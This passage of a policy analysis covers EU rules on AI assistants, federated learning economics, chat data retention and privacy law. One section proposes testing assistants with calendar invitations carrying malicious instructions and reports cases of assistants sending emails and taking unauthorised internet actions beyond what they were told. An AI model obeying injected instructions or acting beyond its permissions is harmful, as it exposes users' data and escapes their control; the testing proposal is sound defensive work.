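Apple faces the same duty on the iPhone, and in June 2026 it decided not to bring its new assistant, Siri AI, to iPhones and iPads in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blames the Commission, saying its reading of the DMA would require Apple to give every other assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI was available. Apple had offered to build a "Trusted System Agent" like the one it recommended for Android. Under that plan, Siri AI would have launched first, and other assistants would have gained access gradually over 18 months.

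The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a different account, quoted in Chan (2026), *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. He said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from introducing new products and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. During the exemption, he said, no other assistant would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

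Both accounts seem to describe the same offer. For the year and a half of what Apple calls a gradual rollout, Siri AI can do things that its competitors can't. An assistant learns its user's habits and people get used to it, so a head start that long could be a large advantage.

Apple could fairly say that the Commission has been more patient with Google. Gemini can keep its privileges for about a year after the July decision, or two years for simultaneous wake words. But Gemini was already on people's phones, and Google now has binding deadlines for specific features. Apple wanted to launch something new first and open it later, on its own timetable.

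Colville's point that Apple already allows other companies' AI systems on Macs applies here too. The DMA does not impose this duty on Macs, and Siri AI is available on them in the EU. Apple could answer that a phone holds more sensitive data and goes everywhere with its owner. That would justify stricter rules for the iPhone, but it doesn't explain why Siri AI should be the only such system on the iPhone in the meantime.

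Apple also loses something by keeping Siri AI out of the EU. If iPhones make up most of the EU's non-Android phones, the EU has perhaps 170 million of them, although many are too old for the new features. Apple may be accepting this loss because it believes the risks are serious, or because it hopes disappointed customers will put pressure on the Commission. It would behave much the same way in either case, so a better sign of its motive would be whether it keeps developing the Trusted System Agent. According to Pixel Envy, Apple told the French site Numerama in June that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors.

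Apple and the Commission have kept talking. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reports a video call on 30 June between Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. In August the Commission published answers to questions about the delay, and Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, found them rather different from Apple's account. By early December, Siri AI had still not reached European iPhones.

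### The same tests for every assistant

Bologa proposes testing which of the security objections are justified. Before an assistant could access someone's calendar and email, it would have to pass a test of whether it can rearrange a meeting safely. Testers would send it an invitation containing malicious instructions, try to make it pass data to an unapproved service, and check that it stops using the calendar when they withdraw permission. They would report which safeguards worked and which failed, but share sensitive details only with the certifiers and the Commission. Google's own assistant would take the same tests.

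Recent cases suggest that even well-known assistants might fail some of them. Bologa cites a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from their account after they told it only to "continue". In a cybersecurity evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards, so the count is weak evidence of how often an ordinary phone assistant would misbehave, but it shows that testers can catch such behaviour.

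Equal tests would make it much harder for Google to use security as an excuse. If Gemini obeyed the malicious invitation and a competitor's assistant ignored it, Google could hardly argue that the competitor was the danger. The tests would also help Google if its warnings proved right. Bologa adds that a competitor may protect privacy better than the operating system's owner does, for example by processing more data on the device, but it can't offer people that choice without access to the same calendar.

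The tests can't show what a company does with data after its assistant has properly received it. An assistant could pass them all and still send a year of appointments to its maker's servers. If the tests were part of Google's terms of access, they would apply only to the five features that have conditions, so an app that wanted just the microphone, camera and screen would not have to take them.

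## What rivals without a device fleet can do

A company without a large fleet of phones can still learn from user data by training a model jointly with other companies, training privately on rented servers, or continuing to collect what its users type. Joint training works best among companies that are similar in size or whose products don't compete much. Private training on servers is feasible for small models, but nobody has shown it for a large chatbot. The leading chatbot companies collect chats, which is simpler and gives their engineers far more to work with.

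### Why a company may refuse to train with a competitor

In cross-silo training, every participant normally receives the finished model. A company that joins therefore improves its competitors' products as well as its own.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, model this problem with two firms that each sell one product. A product's quality is a starting value plus an improvement from training, and each extra unit of data helps a little less than the one before. If the firms train together, both get the improvement that their combined data makes possible. They then set prices. A number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers can replace one product with the other. If the products have qualities v₁ and v₂, firm 1's profit is

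[(2 − γ²)v₁ − γv₂]² / [(1 − γ²)(4 − γ²)²]

and firm 2's is the same with v₁ and v₂ swapped.

Suppose the improvement equals the square root of the amount of data, and γ is 0.5. Firm A starts with a quality of 20 and has 100 units of data. Firm B starts with 15 and has 10 units.

| | Each trains alone | They train together |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A's product | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| Quality of B's product | 18.2 | 25.5 |
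| A's price | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| B's price | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| A's profit | 179 | 156 |
| B's profit | 27 | 82 |

Combining the two firms' data would improve both products, but A will refuse. Ten more units of data would hardly improve A's product, while B's would nearly catch up, so A would have to cut its price and would still lose some customers. Yet the firms' combined profit would rise from 206 to 238, and customers would gain too.

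B could pay A to join. A loses about 22 by joining and B gains 55, so a payment of 40 would leave both better off. With these numbers, A joins without payment only if γ is below about 0.13. B can gain enough to compensate A until γ reaches about 0.69, above which B gains less than A loses. A is more willing to join when the gap in data is smaller. If A had 30 units instead of 100, it would join without payment up to a γ of about 0.48, and two firms with equal amounts of data would always want to join.

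Meng and colleagues also find that a firm that joins will contribute all its data, because holding some back would hurt its own product too much. This finding depends on their assumption that contributing costs nothing. Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (*Cooperate to Compete*, 2026) instead study organisations that must pay to generate artificial training data for the joint model. In their simulations, stronger competition led the organisations to generate less data and reduced their combined benefit. Larger payments between participants, based on each one's contribution, encouraged them to generate more.

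A market leader may care more about its share of customers than about this year's profit. *MarS-FL* (Wu and Yu, 2021) calculates how much of the total improvement each company needs to protect its share. Suppose a leader has 80% of the market and its only competitor has 20%. Each keeps 80% of its customers whatever happens, 2% of customers leave the market, and new customers add 10%. The leader then needs 80% of the total improvement to keep its share, or 61% to lose no more than five percentage points. If it got only 6%, as firm A did in the example above, its share would fall from 80% to 61%.

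This probably exaggerates the danger, because Wu and Yu assume that undecided customers choose a product by how much it has improved rather than by how good it is. Few people would leave an excellent search engine for a poor one that had just become mediocre.

### Agreements that a leader might accept

*FedCompetitors* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes one solution, in which a central server prevents a company's contribution from reaching a competitor, even through a third company. For example, if hospitals A and C compete and B is already helping C, the server would block A from helping B.

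They tested this on intensive-care records from ten American hospitals, with a model that predicted which patients would die. The data was real, but they decided which hospitals to treat as competitors. All ten hospitals got better predictions than by training alone, although one large hospital improved by only 0.2 points on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. The method is useful when only some participants compete. If three chatbot companies all want the same customers, the rule prevents any of them from helping another.

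Another solution is to limit how much each company receives. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) study companies that exchange records directly, and prove that there is always an exchange that leaves every company better off. In the contract they recommend, the company with the most data receives everyone else's, and the others receive just enough to keep their market shares in the same proportion. For example, suppose firm A has 100 units of data, firm B has 10, and accuracy grows with the square root of the data. A would receive all 10 of B's units, B would receive one of A's, and both would become 4.9% more accurate.

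To estimate how much companies might gain from its recommended contract, one study divided 20,000 hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia among 2 to 10 imaginary firms. Profits rose by 8% when there were two very unequal firms and the prediction task was easy, and by up to 68% when there were several similar firms and the task was hard.

A small company is unlikely to catch up with a leader by pooling data with it, since the leader has good reason to accept only terms that preserve its lead. Several small companies have more to gain from pooling with one another to compete with a leader that stays outside. However, the contract requires participants to hand over raw records, which federated learning is meant to avoid. A federated server might get a similar result by giving some participants a weaker version of the model.

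Delgado Fernandez, Brennecke and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning*, also think joint training could help smaller organisations compete with larger ones. They warn that an alliance with a dominant market position may raise antitrust questions, and that it is unclear how authorities would respond. They mention publishing the finished model as one answer, but then the market leader could use it too.

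### Drug companies that train together

Direct competitors in the drug industry have trained models together. From 2019 to 2022, ten companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained models to predict how chemical compounds behave in a project called MELLODDY. They used 2.6 billion confidential measurements of more than 21 million compounds.

All ten companies gained slightly from joint training. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, it closed about 4% of the gap between a company's score and a perfect score on one measure, and 2% on another. On the first measure, a model that scored 0.70 when trained alone would have reached about 0.71.

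The gains were also uneven, with companies that contributed less data gaining more, as the economic models predict. Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist: "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." The larger contributors may have tolerated this because MELLODDY was partly a test of whether the technology worked.

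A more recent project had better results. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how drug molecules fit into them. They used more than 20,000 structures from their own research, which roughly tripled the relevant data. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the joint model made accurate predictions 10 to 11 percentage points more often than the best public model tested. It also beat every version trained on a single company's data. Apheris coordinates the network and provides its software, so it has an interest in good results. But three of the five companies have since joined AstraZeneca in a second project, to predict how strongly drug molecules bind to their targets, so they probably found the first one worthwhile.

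The model belongs to the companies that trained it, so a pool can give its members an advantage over companies outside it, including smaller ones that nobody invited. In Eli Lilly's TuneLab, by contrast, other companies use Lilly's models and in return let Lilly train those models on their data. These companies get tools they might not have been able to build, but Lilly decides who can join. More than 600 companies applied, and by April 2026 Lilly had accepted about 50.

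Drug companies can share models with rivals at less risk than chatbot companies can, because they compete mainly by selling medicines, and the shared models help only with the early choice of which molecules to test. Aled Edwards, who heads a public research consortium, told Amsen that AI might cut the first year of drug development to six months, in a process that takes 10 to 20 years. A competitor with a slightly better prediction tool is no immediate threat to a medicine already on the market, so γ, in the terms Meng and colleagues use, is low. It is much higher for a chatbot or a keyboard, because the model is most of the product.

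Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that drug companies might do better to produce new data together and publish it than to train models jointly. AstraZeneca has joined a project that does this. Chatbot companies can't easily do the same with their most useful data, because it consists of other people's conversations.

### What federated training costs a smaller company

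The British and American governments have promoted joint training. They ran prize competitions for privacy-preserving federated learning in 2022 and 2023, and officials from both countries then wrote a series of articles on how to use it. The last in the series, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), announced joint work by the two countries' cancer registries on rare childhood cancers. Neither registry has enough cases alone, and because they don't compete for customers, they avoid the problem that would stop firm A.

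Companies have been slower to take it up. The unit's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024), written with the UK's data protection regulator, notes that organisations use the newer privacy-enhancing technologies for a fairly small number of purposes. It describes several costs of federated learning compared with putting all the data in one place:

- The software is less mature, and few engineers have used it on complicated real projects.
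- Data scientists can't explore the data freely, so they find it harder to try out ideas and trace faults.
- Each participant does part of the computing, but the total can be higher than in a single data centre.
- Lawyers for the different organisations may argue for a long time about how much protection is enough.

Federated learning also saves organisations the expense of building and guarding a large central database, and a thief who breaks into one organisation doesn't get everyone's records. The unit gives no figures for the costs or the savings because they depend so much on the project. According to an earlier article from the unit, also called *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), organisations often struggle to explain the costs and benefits, which makes it hard to justify the investment to their managers.

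Many of these costs are no lower for a company with fewer users, so they are harder for a small company to afford. A company with two million users may need a team nearly as skilled as Google's, and would probably have to hire some of the same people.

A smaller company with a popular app can still run federated learning itself. Florian Hartmann and colleagues did this in Mozilla's Firefox browser and described it in *Federated Learning for Ranking Browser History Suggestions* (2019). When someone types in the address bar, Firefox suggests pages they have visited before. Engineers had tuned the formula for ranking these suggestions by hand. The team instead had users' browsers work out adjustments to the formula from the suggestions people chose, and send back only those adjustments. In their test, people typed on average over half a character less before finding the page they wanted.

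Mozilla does not appear to have turned the experiment into a permanent system. The benefit was small, and Mozilla may have found better uses for its engineers' time. The experiment does show that a company can train models on people's computers without owning the operating system. But Firefox has well over 100 million users, far more than most start-ups have, and ranking web addresses takes only a tiny model.

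### Learning from chats on sealed servers

A chatbot company doesn't need to train on users' phones, because users already send their messages to its servers. Its app could encrypt each chat for a trusted execution environment, where the company could train a differentially private model without letting employees see the conversations.

Rivals without a device fleet can easily rent hardware for sealed computing from Microsoft (Azure Confidential Computing) or Amazon (AWS Nitro Enclaves). A company with a popular chatbot also has enough users to hide each person's contribution, and it could collect their chats without waiting for a phone to be idle and charging.

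Model size is a bigger problem. A chatbot can have tens of thousands of times as many parameters as the keyboard models that Google trains on sealed servers. No large AI developer has announced that it trains its main chatbot on customers' chats this way.

A company could begin with a smaller model, such as one that predicts whether a user will be satisfied with an answer. It could train this model privately on real chats and then use it to choose between several answers from the large model. The company would learn from its users without reading their messages, though much less than it could by reading them.

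Some companies offer private answers but not private training. Besides Apple, Google and Meta, they include Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal. A start-up without a phone platform can evidently match the largest companies' promise of private answers. But unlike its competitors, Confer gives up the chance to improve its product by studying conversations.

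Sealed servers also leave a company dependent on whoever makes them. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns that an undiscovered hardware flaw, or a break-in at the supplier, could undermine the protection. Testing is also harder because engineers can't see the data their program failed on. For a company that already stores chats legally, private training therefore means more work for a less useful result. It makes most sense for a company that has promised not to read its users' messages, or whose customers would leave if it read them.

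### Collecting chats unless the user objects

The largest chatbot companies have chosen to collect. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had broadly similar terms:

| Service | Training on personal accounts | How long the company keeps chats | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | No training by default |
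| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | No training by default |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes, unless the user switches off saved activity | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that reviewers have seen | No training without permission |

Anthropic's change of policy shows how valuable companies think chat data is. Unlike OpenAI, it had generally not trained on consumers' chats. In August 2025 it asked users to choose whether to allow this, and showed existing users a window with the switch already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning it off let Anthropic train on their new chats and any old ones they reopened.

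The default setting probably matters more than the wording. If people mostly keep whatever chat setting they start with, as the shoppers in the gift card experiment mostly kept what they started with, a company that collects chats by default will get far more data than one that has to ask.

A company that keeps users' chats for five years can train several generations of models on them. Its engineers can go back to the chats whenever they discover a new fault, which on-device learning does not allow. They can also use the chats to train a model of any size, without adding noise.

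OpenAI can also learn from people who have opted out. If one of them rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training. These conversations are useful because people often give a thumbs down when something has gone wrong. On-device training could use the rating too, but nobody at the company could read the conversation to find out what had annoyed the user.

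Keeping all this data has its own risks. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves, as evidence in the New York Times's copyright suit against it. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds. A company that never receives its users' conversations can't hand them over to a court or lose them to hackers.

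Collecting chats also does little for a new company, which has no users yet. It does little for companies that sell mainly to businesses either, because the usual terms exclude business customers' data from training. Device fleets are irrelevant to both problems. OpenAI had no phones when it launched ChatGPT, and it got its data by attracting users.

If a law or a platform rule banned server-side collection, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose an important source of training data and have no phones on which to train instead. But Google would lose the same kind of data from Gemini, and training its keyboard models on phones would not make up for the loss. Apple would lose least, because it says it doesn't train its models on what people ask Siri. The argument that strict privacy rules favour phone platforms is therefore stronger for Apple than for Google, at least in chatbots.

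## How privacy law treats on-device training and server-side collection

No European law bans server-side collection outright, and the current rules only partly favour on-device training. The GDPR places more duties on a company that collects chats, which must justify keeping them and delete them when users ask. But a company that trains on phones generally needs its users' consent under an older law about access to people's devices, whereas one that already holds the chats can often train on them unless users object. A reform now going through the EU's institutions would widen this gap.

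This section applies the same legal questions to two imaginary companies. One makes a phone keyboard and trains its word suggestions on users' phones. The other runs a chatbot and trains it on conversations it keeps on its servers.

### Whether updates and models are personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data. If the keyboard maker received only anonymous numbers, it could keep them indefinitely. Information is personal if somebody could identify the person it relates to by means they are reasonably likely to use, and in September 2025 the EU's highest court clarified whose means count.

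The case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers, and kept the key linking the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the agency had not told people about Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that coded comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient that can't trace them (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). But the agency could trace them, so it had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach because the same file can be personal data for one organisation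 and not for another.

The ruling did not concern federated learning. Applied to what a keyboard maker's server receives, it suggests roughly this:

| What the server receives | What the company could learn | Probable status for the company |
|---|---|---|
| One phone's unprotected update | Often the words the user typed | Personal data |
| The total of thousands of masked updates | Perhaps that somebody typed a rare word, but not who | Depends on the safeguards |
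| The same total with strong differential privacy | Almost nothing about any one person | Probably anonymous |
| Text encrypted for a sealed processor | Nothing directly, but its own program processes the text | Personal data |

The second row is the hardest to judge. A company that runs secure aggregation could in principle cheat when the phones exchange keys, and a regulator would have to decide whether cheating is a means the company is "reasonably likely" to use. The AEPD and the EDPS ask for a technical and legal analysis in each case. The UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit suggests what such an analysis should cover, including whether an attacker could see a single phone's update, follow the model's changes over time or manipulate the model.

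The last row matters for Google's newest system because a company that trains on sealed servers takes on some of the duties that come with holding users' text.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It wants those authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract training data about a person from it, or get such data by asking it questions, is insignificant.

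The keyboard maker should find this easier to show, because its model is small and differential privacy limits what the model can reveal about anyone. A chatbot with hundreds of billions of parameters may repeat passages from its training data, and its maker has to rely mostly on filters and on testing whether attacks succeed.

The opinion sets no maximum ε. With an ε of 1, the mathematical guarantee is strong evidence by itself. With an ε of 10, the guarantee permits so much leakage in theory that the company would also need good test results. Google has reached an ε of 0.994 in Brazil but 8.19 in Portugal, so a larger fleet of devices can make both the engineering and the legal argument easier.

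The GDPR covers processing on the phone, so the keyboard maker can't escape the law altogether, even if its model is perfectly anonymous. Calvi and colleagues feared that it might, but anonymity reduces the company's duties only once the data becomes anonymous.

### Who is responsible when the phone does the computing

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. The keyboard maker can count as the controller of messages it never sees, because it writes the training program and decides what the phone sends back, while the phone's owner may not know that any training takes place.

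The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2018, in a case about Jehovah's Witnesses who made notes on the people they visited. It held that the religious community could be a controller jointly with its members because it organised and encouraged the visits, even though it had no access to the notes. On that reasoning, a company is responsible for the training even if the data stays on the phone, so it has to tell users about the training and have a legal ground for it.

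Training across several organisations is more complicated. *AI and federated learning*, a guide for drug companies by the law firm Hogan Lovells, raises the possibility that the participants are joint controllers. They would then have to agree who informs patients and who answers their requests. Large companies already have lawyers for this, but a few start-ups training a model together might spend much of their budget on the agreement.

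### The legal ground for training

Of the GDPR's six legal grounds, companies mostly consider two for training. Consent has to be a free and active choice, which users can later withdraw. Legitimate interest requires no permission, but the EDPB expects a company to show three things:

- The company has a real and lawful interest, such as improving a chatbot that helps its users.
- It needs the data for that purpose and has no less intrusive way of achieving it.
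- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

A chatbot company has good reason to prefer legitimate interest as its legal basis, because it can leave training switched on and let users object, and most people probably never will.

A large platform's use of federated learning could make the second requirement harder for its competitors to meet. Google has shown that a company can train a good keyboard model without uploading anybody's messages. A rival that wants to collect typed text will therefore struggle to argue that it has no less intrusive option, even if it has too few phones to copy Google's method. The law might take account of what is practical for a small company, but the rival's lawyers would have to make that case, so Google would have raised the rival's costs without any lobbying.

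The same argument doesn't yet work against chatbots. But if Google or Apple ever trained a large chatbot privately, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to defend collecting chats.

Sensitive information is already a problem for companies that train on chatbot conversations. The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing information about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but legitimate interest alone is not enough. People tell chatbots about their depression and ask them how to leave their husbands. A company can try to filter such conversations out of its training data, but it will miss some.

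People type the same things on a keyboard, so the keyboard maker also needs an exception. But it can ask for explicit consent when it asks for permission to use the phone.

### What storage limits and deletion requests cost

The chatbot company has to explain why it needs to keep each kind of data and for how long. Anthropic's five-year retention period may be defensible if old conversations improve new models. The chatbot company also needs systems to find a user's conversations, give the person a copy and delete them on request, normally within a month. If it has sent some to human raters, it has to find those copies too.

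A keyboard maker that deletes model updates after combining them has little to search when a user makes a request about their data. The GDPR also says that a company that can't tell whose data it holds need not collect extra information just to answer such a request. The user's text is on their phone, and deleting it there keeps it out of later training.

Neither company can easily remove one person's influence from a model it has already trained. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu) points out that this makes the right to object largely theoretical for data already in a model. This hardly matters for a keyboard model with strong differential privacy, which would have been almost the same without that person's data. But if a chatbot has memorised someone's address, the company may have to block answers that reveal it or retrain the model.

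If a company trains a model unlawfully, the EDPB says that authorities may order it to delete the training data or even the model. But if the model really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the training broke the law. Strong differential privacy can therefore also help a company keep using a model it trained unlawfully, though the company can still be fined for the training.

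The keyboard maker can comply with the GDPR more easily. If the GDPR were the only law that applied, the claim that privacy rules favour on-device learning would be mostly right.

### The rule about reading people's devices

Article 5(3) of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive, which is best known for cookie banners, requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or reads information already there. It has exceptions for transmitting a message and for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly asked for. It covers non-personal as well as personal information, so anonymising a model update does not exempt it.

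The rule fits federated learning fairly well. The keyboard maker puts a training program on the phone that reads what the user typed and sends back numbers computed from the text. In guidelines completed in October 2024, the EDPB took the view that a company gains access to information on a device when its software processes the information there and sends the result to a server, so local processing is not by itself a defence.

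The company could argue that training is part of the keyboard service. This argument would be convincing for a model that learns one user's vocabulary and never leaves the phone. It is less convincing for a shared model, because the keyboard can suggest words to one user without sending an update that improves suggestions for everyone else. Under the usual reading of "strictly necessary", the company should ask for the user's consent first.

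The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box for cookies does not count as consent. The same applies to a switch that is already on, so Apple's opt-in fits the rule better than Gboard's opt-out.

The chatbot company also needs to store and read some information on the phone to run its app. But users send it their messages to get answers, so receiving those messages is necessary for the service. Article 5(3) no longer applies once the messages are on the server, because the company can train on them without going back to the phone. It can therefore rely on an opt-out even though it holds a copy of every message, while a company that trains on the phone and leaves the text there has to ask permission.

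The keyboard maker would be exempt from the consent rule only if the keyboard had to send messages to its server to work. A keyboard designed around a large model in the cloud might meet that condition. The GDPR would still apply, and users might be horrified, but the consent rule would no longer discourage the more intrusive design.

Requiring consent also hurts small fleets more. Suppose one user in five agrees, and each company trains for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round. Using the simplified formula for privacy loss from the discussion of fleet size:

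| Phones before asking | Phones after asking | ρ before | ρ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 4 million | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Privacy loss rises fivefold for both companies, but the larger one still offers a strong guarantee and the smaller one doesn't. The larger company may also get more people to agree if it can ask them while they set up a new phone.

The rule may still be justified. Phones hold messages, photographs and searches that their owners never meant to share, and owners can reasonably want a say in whether a company's program reads them, even if only numbers leave the phone. It is odd, however, that the law requires less of a company that already has the data.

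### A limit that binds only gatekeepers

Article 5(2) of the DMA bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a designated service, such as a search engine or social network, with personal data from its other services or from other companies, unless the user consents. It also restricts using data from a designated service in a separate service. The gatekeeper can't rely on legitimate interest instead of consent, and if a user refuses, it must wait a year before asking again for the same purpose.

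The European Commission enforced the ban in April 2025 by fining Meta €200 million. Meta had, for a time, made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying for a subscription and accepting personalised advertising based on combined data. The Commission wanted a third option that used less personal data.

Google would therefore need consent to build a profile of someone from their searches, YouTube history and conversations with Gemini. The first companies the Commission designated, in 2023, included Alphabet (Google's parent), Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but no stand-alone chatbot company. A chatbot company outside the DMA could combine its chats with other data under the GDPR's more flexible rules. Here the law favours rivals without phones, although most of them have much less data to combine.

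It is less clear how the ban applies to training. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. In the court's preliminary view, putting the posts into one large training set was not "combining" them under the DMA, because Meta did not intend to link data about a particular user across services.

That reasoning could, oddly, treat federated learning more strictly than server-side collection. A phone that trains a model on its owner's messages, searches and music links data about one person, even though nobody else sees the link, while a server that pools millions of people's posts may not link data about any one of them. Google and Apple would be unwise to assume that on-device training puts them outside the ban, and asking for consent would again be safest.

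### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI regulation took effect in July 2026. The part that would change the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive is still a proposal.

The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two will negotiate. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the camps in Parliament far apart in October, so agreement may take a while. In its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy.

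The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would no longer be personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains. The Banco Popular ruling takes a similar approach, but writing it into the definition would have given the keyboard maker a much firmer basis for treating masked totals as anonymous. The Commission would also have gained the power to set technical criteria. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both changes. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the new wording "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

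The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged but added a narrower rule under which coded data is not personal for a third party that can't identify anyone from it. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that a company processing data on someone else's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR. The rule would do little for a keyboard maker that runs its own training, because the maker is not a third party. A chatbot company that buys coded text from a website could benefit if it can't identify the writers, though its own models may be good at identifying them.

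Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised an earlier Council draft for moving the test into the explanatory part of the law, which is not binding. That is a fair complaint for companies that want certainty. But a company that controls both the phone's software and the server has more ways to identify people than most companies do, and a looser definition could have let it judge its own safeguards too generously.

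In April, governments in the EU Council rejected a proposed article that would let companies use legitimate interest as the legal ground for training AI on personal data, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October they had accepted a version of it, now called Article 88 bis. Cornelißen explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could object to the use of their data for AI whatever the legal ground.

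The chatbot company would gain most from this. It may well rely on legitimate interest already, but a court could still reject that basis, and the new article would make that less likely. ICLE welcomed the Commission's version because it thought the EDPB's guidance gave companies too little certainty. Legal certainty is probably worth more to a start-up than to Google, which can afford years of litigation.

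noyb thinks the article favours the largest companies. In *KI* (2026), it argued that a September draft would let OpenAI, Google, Meta and others use almost any personal data they had gathered over decades, without weighing anyone's interests case by case. The claim about weighing interests looks exaggerated, because the adopted text still requires it, according to Cornelißen. But noyb is right that permission to use old data helps companies with a lot of it, such as Meta with its twenty years of posts, more than a new chatbot company that has none.

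The article would help the keyboard maker much less. The Council kept Article 5(3) and rejected the Commission's plan to move most of the cookie rules into the GDPR. Its new list of exemptions covers security, a website's own anonymous visitor statistics and the functions of a service the user has asked for, but not model training as such. Counting how many people use a feature might qualify as statistics, but training a shared model probably would not be exempt unless regulators interpreted a keyboard's "functions" broadly. Under a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), companies could not rely on legitimate interest where another law explicitly requires consent. This would also preserve the DMA's ban on combining data.

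The chatbot company might gain less than it hopes from a proposed exception for sensitive information. The exception would apply only when such information is in the training data by accident, and the company would have to remove any it found. If removal were impossible or took disproportionate effort, the company would have to stop the model from revealing the information. Under the June draft, the exception does not cover sensitive information that people give to an AI system while using it, which would include a chat about depression. If the final law keeps this limit, the exception will help companies that train on web pages much more than those that train on conversations.

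The Commission's original explanation of the AI rule listed privacy-preserving training among the safeguards that should count in a company's favour. The June draft appears to drop that passage. Keeping it would have given the chatbot company a reason to invest in sealed servers, because better protection would have strengthened its legal ground. A clear exemption from Article 5(3) for training with secure aggregation and strong differential privacy would help the keyboard maker more, though Parliament would have to decide how much protection is enough.

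### How American law differs

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Many states have their own laws, which mostly allow companies to collect ordinary data for a disclosed purpose but give users rights such as deletion. Rules for children's data and health records are stricter. No general American rule makes a keyboard maker get the kind of consent required under Article 5(3), so both imaginary companies can usually train by default if they are honest about it.

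The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos because the company had misled users about the technology. The EDPB's threat to order a model's deletion is similar, but it addresses the lack of a legal ground rather than deception.

On-device processing sometimes has a clearer advantage in American law than in Europe, where a company can be responsible for data it never receives. Illinois restricts companies that collect or possess people's biometric data. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim against Apple over Face ID and Touch ID because the data stayed on users' devices and under their control.

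### Which rule burdens which company

European law does not consistently favour either on-device training or server-side collection. Its main protection for stored data burdens the chatbot company, while the one for devices burdens the keyboard maker. A phone platform is in the best legal position when it processes data on the device only to serve the device's owner, as Apple often does, because it then doesn't need to store conversations or collect updates to train a shared model.

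| Rule | Keyboard maker that trains on phones | Chatbot company that collects chats | Heavier burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: legal ground for training | Can ask for consent along with access to the phone | Can often use legitimate interest, but has to defend it | Chatbot company |
| GDPR: sensitive information | Can ask for explicit consent | Has to filter chats or ask for explicit consent | Chatbot company |
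| GDPR: storage and deletion | Has few records on its servers | Has to justify, find and delete stored chats | Chatbot company |
| GDPR: status of the finished model | Can point to differential privacy | Has to show that the model does not reveal training data | Chatbot company |
| ePrivacy: access to devices | Generally needs consent to send updates | Needs no further consent under this rule to train on chats it has received | Keyboard maker |
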